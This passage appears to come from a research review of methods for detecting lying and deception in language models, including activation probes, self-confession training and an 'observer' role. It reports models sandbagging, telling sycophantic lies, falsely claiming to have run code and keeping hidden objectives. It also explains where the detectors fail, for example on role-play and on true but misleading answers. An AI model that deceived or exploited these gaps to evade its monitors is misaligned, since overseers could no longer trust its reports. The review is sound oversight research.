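A model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, researchers showed a model examples in which the correct option was starred, then put a star next to a wrong option. The model chose the starred option and justified it without mentioning the star, which the researchers labelled a lie about its reasoning. But if the process that wrote the explanation had no information about what drove the choice, the model was making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and training can't teach it to report information it doesn't have access to.

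Some of the responses labelled as lies may also not be intended to mislead. A model with little confidence in its answer may agree with the user because of how the question is framed. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model favors statements presented as its own, it changed 46% of them. A detector trained on unintentional agreement labelled as lying may learn to recognize agreement rather than lying.

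The third possibility is that the setting changed the model's beliefs. While playing a company's spokesperson, a model may represent the cover story as true. The detector would then learn to recognize a change of role, which would explain why training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. Under all three, a detector could do well on familiar lies by learning what each setting looks like, and the pattern of successes supports this. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw pictures with text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve claiming or faking an inability. Training on other types of lie hardly helped detect deliberate underperformance.

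### Deception probes

Probes might avoid these problems because they don't depend on the model's own reports. The best-known results come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains how the probes are trained. One prompt tells the model to be honest and another tells it to be deceptive. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same true fact as the model's reply, but cut off the end so that the sentence could still turn out true or false. A classifier then learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the reply. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations should reflect an intention to deceive.

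Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe had AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999 on role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). It caught at least 96% of deceptive replies in their results, at a threshold with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set this threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC values.

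In 2026 another researcher trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and got a very different result. Each probe learned from one of the three test sets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging). On new examples from the same set, AUROC averaged 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the other two sets it averaged 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, at 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive.

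The second test used much smaller models, but the two tests can't show how much of the gap comes from size because they also differed in other ways. The Apollo probes were trained on matched pairs with identical wording, while the later probes were trained on free-form dialogues or multiple-choice answers and could pick up the style of either. The small models were also given replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model instead of generating the lies themselves.

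### Does size or training data explain the gap?

Several results suggest that lies are easier to detect in larger or more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, that had been given reasons to lie about trivia. Every detector worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. *Caught in the Act* (2025) also reports more accurate probes on larger models, but the small models were worse at deceiving. A classifier labeled 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's attempts as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Some of a small model's "lies" may therefore be failed attempts at deception, which a probe should not flag.

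Other results show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of honest and deceptive prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B, while the choice of facts explained less than 5% on either model. These percentages compare probes within each model, so they don't show whether model size matters.

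With Apollo's original prompts, the probe on Gemma 2 9B had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. It scored 0.984 on a part of Liars' Bench where the researchers had explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a part of MASK where the pressure to lie came from a role. It scored 0.518 on sandbagging, compared with Apollo's result of over 0.96 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The prompts were the same, so this gap must come from the model or its replies.

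Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Using the best probe for each of the ten sets raised the average AUROC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases. Matching probes therefore help an overseer who knows what kind of deception to expect.

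The clearest evidence about training data comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, in which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed. They tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a claim as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

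A third test separated truth from instruction-following. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUROC for five of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
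|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues: answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

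Most of the earlier probes had apparently learned to treat an answer that follows instructions as a true one. The researchers fixed this by adding training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer. Without that contrast, a large model and 130,000 examples were not enough. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data was designed to pass that kind of test, but the probe also did best on the characters, which it had not seen in training.

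Ying and colleagues likewise needed examples of sycophantic lies to detect them reliably, and their results were similar for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Probes can sometimes transfer without such examples, though. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.873 when probes trained on one way of eliciting lies were tested on another within the same model family, although some of that success depended on the structure of the prompts.

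A model's size probably affects how clearly it represents that it is lying, while a probe's training data determine whether the probe detects that signal or something that merely accompanies it. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more such accompanying signals remain to be found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

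### Lies that training has built in

Liars' Bench includes both lies the model is prompted to tell and lies it has been fine-tuned to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, the *Liars' Bench* paper found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that the detectors often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, particularly when the conversation did not reveal the lie.

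Part of this failure may come from the threshold, which the benchmark sets so that a detector flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). If scores shift in a new setting, a probe can rank lies above honest answers and still place nearly all of the responses on the same side of the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues' own results show both problems. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, where 0.5 is chance. On lies that models were prompted to tell, their version of the Apollo probe scored 0.85. On their 13 fine-tuned models it scored 0.52, meaning it flagged lies only about four percentage points more often than honest answers. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. The probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" did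 somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

A language model that read the fine-tuned models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but can't support a confident claim about what a model believes.

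### True statements that mislead

A model can also deceive without lying. In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had held one for about six months, which was true but falsely implied that he had never held a personal account. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the case to challenge Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector for statements the model knows to be false would catch all strategic deception.

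Berger wrote three possible answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a lie, and one that was misleading but not false. Asked which industry Broadcom works in, for example, a model could mislead by replying that the company originally made LEDs. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times. Mistral 7B mostly failed at the task.

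Berger then trained some truth probes on single statements and others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as deceptive.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
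| Gemma 2 9B | single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogues caught more of them and reduced false alarms, so the misses were partly due to the training data. It is less clear what the dialogue probes detected. Some misleading answers avoided the question. One responded to a question about a hippopotamus's diet with a fact about African predators, and a probe might flag that answer because it is strange. The models also had not chosen the answers on which the probes were tested, so the probes could not have been detecting an intention to deceive.

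A probe that doesn't flag a true but misleading statement has made no error under the definition used here. The statement could still mislead an overseer, and detecting that would require predicting what the listener will conclude as well as checking whether the statement is true.

### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehavior, rather than rely on signals it already produces. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes two attempts. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the answer's reward. The confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. In the other attempt, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, which also made the models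 more likely to admit hidden objectives.

A model can confess only what it has registered, so a confession can't reveal a sincere mistake. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) makes the related criticism that training for honesty does not by itself improve what a model can accurately report about its own behavior. The paper's method trains models for that accuracy directly.

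Its method adds a third role, the "observer", to the usual user and assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations behind the assistant's answers, but its training rewards only accuracy. Someone can ask it a question at any point in a conversation, and the assistant never sees the question or the reply.

Training on Qwen3.6-27B had two stages. In the first, the observer learned to predict what the assistant was about to do, using questions based on five sampled replies to the same prompt. It also learned to explain replies that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. In the second stage, the observer reasoned about how the assistant's behavior would change if someone edited the prompt. It stated a probability, and its reward was a Brier score based on what the assistant did with the edited prompt.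 Throughout, the researchers trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

They tested the observer on sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as having run code, and answers that shifted with irrelevant information about values. The table gives the average AUROC without written reasoning.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
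| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| A model trained to describe activations in words | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model, with the observer's training data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model, with the observer's training data | 0.647 |

The first two rows are a better test of third-person questions than Hopkins and colleagues' prompts, because the training was similar in both rows. The third-person role still did better, but by only 0.03.

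The last two rows are the evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. The researchers take the large gap as a sign of privileged access, the subject of the earlier dispute over introspection. But the two larger models also did far worse than the model that read the conversation with no special training (0.828). Their training to describe another model's behavior may have gone badly, in which case the gap overstates the value of shared weights. The observer might also do well by working out how it would have answered without the pressure, which doesn't require inspecting a stored belief.

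The average also includes sycophancy and answers influenced by values, which are not clearly lying, and the observer gained most on these two. It roughly matched the best existing method on false claims about running code or being human, and did slightly worse on lies under pressure. When all methods wrote out their reasoning first, the observer averaged 0.823, against 0.822 for GLM-5.3, a much larger model that only read the conversation.

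Training the observer also unexpectedly made follow-up questions to the assistant itself work better, raising the average AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892. All these results come from a single model with its reasoning switched off, and the test of cheating had only 40 examples. The researchers did not try the method on models with hidden objectives, where Cooney and colleagues' probes failed.

The design has one advantage over calibration training, which is that its reward requires checking the assistant's behavior rather than the truth of its answers. Developers can therefore test this kind of report even on questions that have no answer key. In a moral dilemma, for example, they can check whether the assistant changes its verdict when the user disagrees, even if nobody knows which verdict is right. A good score shows that the observer can tell when the assistant's answer depends on pressure, but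 not that the answer it gives without pressure is right.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 1% of which are lies, and a detector catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It would flag 95 lies and 99 honest answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
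| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 194 alarms are real, or 49%. In general, if a share b of answers are lies, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of honest answers, then

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 9%. It falls almost as far if lies stay at 1% of answers and the detector is weaker. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models that Cooney and colleagues tested, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If that meant it caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 9% of honest answers, it would raise 982 alarms in 10,000 answers, and only 91 would be real.

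The false-alarm rate is also the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. Researchers often set it using ordinary requests, but a monitor may run on conversations full of conflict and role-play, where honest answers can look suspicious. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the Apollo probe flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because a spokesperson is expected to lie. If the false-alarm rate in such conversations were 5% instead of 1%, only 16% of the alarms in the first example would be real.

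A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag about 90 of the 95 lies and only one of the 99 honest answers. But if both detectors react to role-play, the second may repeat nearly all of the first's false alarms.

The original detector is still very useful for deciding which answers to check first. A reviewer who investigated the 194 alarms would find 95 lies, while 194 answers picked at random would contain about two. The detector is less useful for deciding which answers to accept. Only five of the other 9,806 answers are lies, but some may be sincere mistakes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were sincere mistakes, a perfect lie detector would remove all 100 lies but none of the mistakes, and the share of wrong answers would fall only from 11% to 10.1%.
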